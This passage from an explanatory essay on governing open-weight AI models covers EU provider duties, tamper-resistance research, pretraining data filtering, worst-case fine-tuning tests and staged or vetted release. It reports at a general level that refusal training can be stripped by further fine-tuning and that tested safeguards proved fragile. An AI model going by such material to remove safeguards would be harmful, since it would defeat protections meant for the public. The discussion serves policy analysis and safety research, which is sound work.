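A restriction that excludes the EU can shift a legal duty to another company. Suppose a developer supplies a model only outside the EU and clearly forbids its distribution and use in the EU. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission says that company should count as the model's provider. The exclusion then has an effect even if the developer never sues anyone.

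Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a model's recall from the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall could end official downloads in Europe, but it wouldn't delete private copies. Chae and colleagues add that the EU and California rules on disclosing safety risks mainly apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Many of the image generators used to make abusive pictures are probably far below that threshold.

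### Limits inside the weights

A technical limit applies to every copy, even if its owner has never heard of the developer. But the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests usually comes late in the process and is often easy to undo, as the altered versions of Amazon's Ergo showed.

Researchers have tried to make such safeguards survive further training, but the results have been fragile. Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues (2024) retested two published methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that safeguards that had looked durable could fail after small changes to the tests. They advise researchers to claim protection only against the kinds of attack they have carefully tested. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues still counted easily removed safeguards among the distinctive problems of open-weight models.

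Leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start has worked better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues filtered material about biological threats out of the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool.

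This is the most promising technical result for open weights, but Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as those models, and a larger model may be better at inferring what the filter removed. The developer also has to decide what to exclude before training, and a mistake could require retraining from scratch. Filtering also leaves legitimate biologists with a less knowledgeable model.

Filtering suits harms that depend on rare knowledge. Larch can write a threat because it can write dialogue, and no filter could remove one skill without affecting the other. Cybersecurity lies in between, since finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. Changing the weights cannot make a company pay a licence fee.

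A developer can also test the worst case before it releases a model's weights. In 2025, OpenAI did this for its gpt-oss models by training a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the copy was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model already on the market. OpenAI then released the weights. Such a test doesn't restrict how people use the weights, but it takes place while the developer can still decide to keep the model private.

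### Choosing who gets the weights

A developer can control access in several ways:

| Method | Whom it binds | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Nobody, once the last stage is public | Delay for legitimate users | A rival publishes an equivalent model first |
| Vetted downloads | People who pass the checks and accept the terms | Staff time, and the exclusion of people without credentials | One recipient leaks the files |
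| Hosted model only | Every customer with an account | The developer runs the machines, and users can't modify or keep the model | Misuse looks like ordinary work, or someone steals the weights |

OpenAI staged the release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the smallest version in February and the full 1.5-billion-parameter version in November. It used the months between to look for misuse. But two graduate students published a replica of the full model that August. A staged release gives people time to prepare only if nobody else can build the same model, and the developer needs a plan for what to do if the early stages reveal a problem.

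Meta vetted researchers who asked for the first Llama in February 2023, but somebody leaked the weights about a week later. A leak becomes more likely as more people receive the weights. If each recipient independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 recipients and 63% with 1,000. Vetting therefore works better for a few dozen laboratories than for a whole profession.

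European rules also complicate vetting. The Commission treats collecting personal data as a form of payment, so a developer that collects it can lose its exemption unless it uses the data only for the model's security and makes no commercial gain from it. A download gate that also builds a marketing list would not meet these conditions.

The developer of a hosted model can change the rules for everyone overnight, which worries customers who depend on the model. A compromise is to give the weights to several hosting companies under negotiated contracts without publishing them. Customers could then choose between suppliers, but every host would need good security, and outside researchers would still not have the weights.

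### What openness is worth, and what six months can buy

A researcher with the weights can examine a model's internal workings, repeat an experiment on exactly the same version and test safeguards without the developer's approval. The studies of tamper resistance depended on such access. Open weights also let hosting companies compete to sell the same model, and let a small firm adapt a model it could not afford to train.

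Open weights also free users from dependence on one supplier. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines can keep patient records in the building, and can keep using the model if the developer closes or raises its prices. Revocable terms weaken that assurance, because a hospital can't plan around permission that may end within days. NTIA weighed these benefits against the risks in 2024 and recommended that the US government monitor open weights but not restrict them at that time.

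The argument is harder for a model that can break into computer networks. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If the gap stays the same, by April or May 2027 people will be able to download models with cybersecurity abilities that only hosted models had in October 2026. Developers could then no longer cut off an attacker's access to those abilities by closing an account.

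Those months are useful if defenders spend them finding and fixing flaws. Open models can help with the fixes, especially when a company won't send its code to an outside service. Courts and legislatures work much more slowly. California's Act took effect about two years after it passed, and the Vizio case has lasted more than five years.

One developer can't extend the period by much. If the maker of the best open model delays its release by three months but a rival publishes an equal model after one, the public waits only one extra month. Withholding a model that is no better than what people can already download adds almost no safety and denies users the benefits of openness. Delay makes the most sense when worst-case testing shows that a model would give attackers something new.
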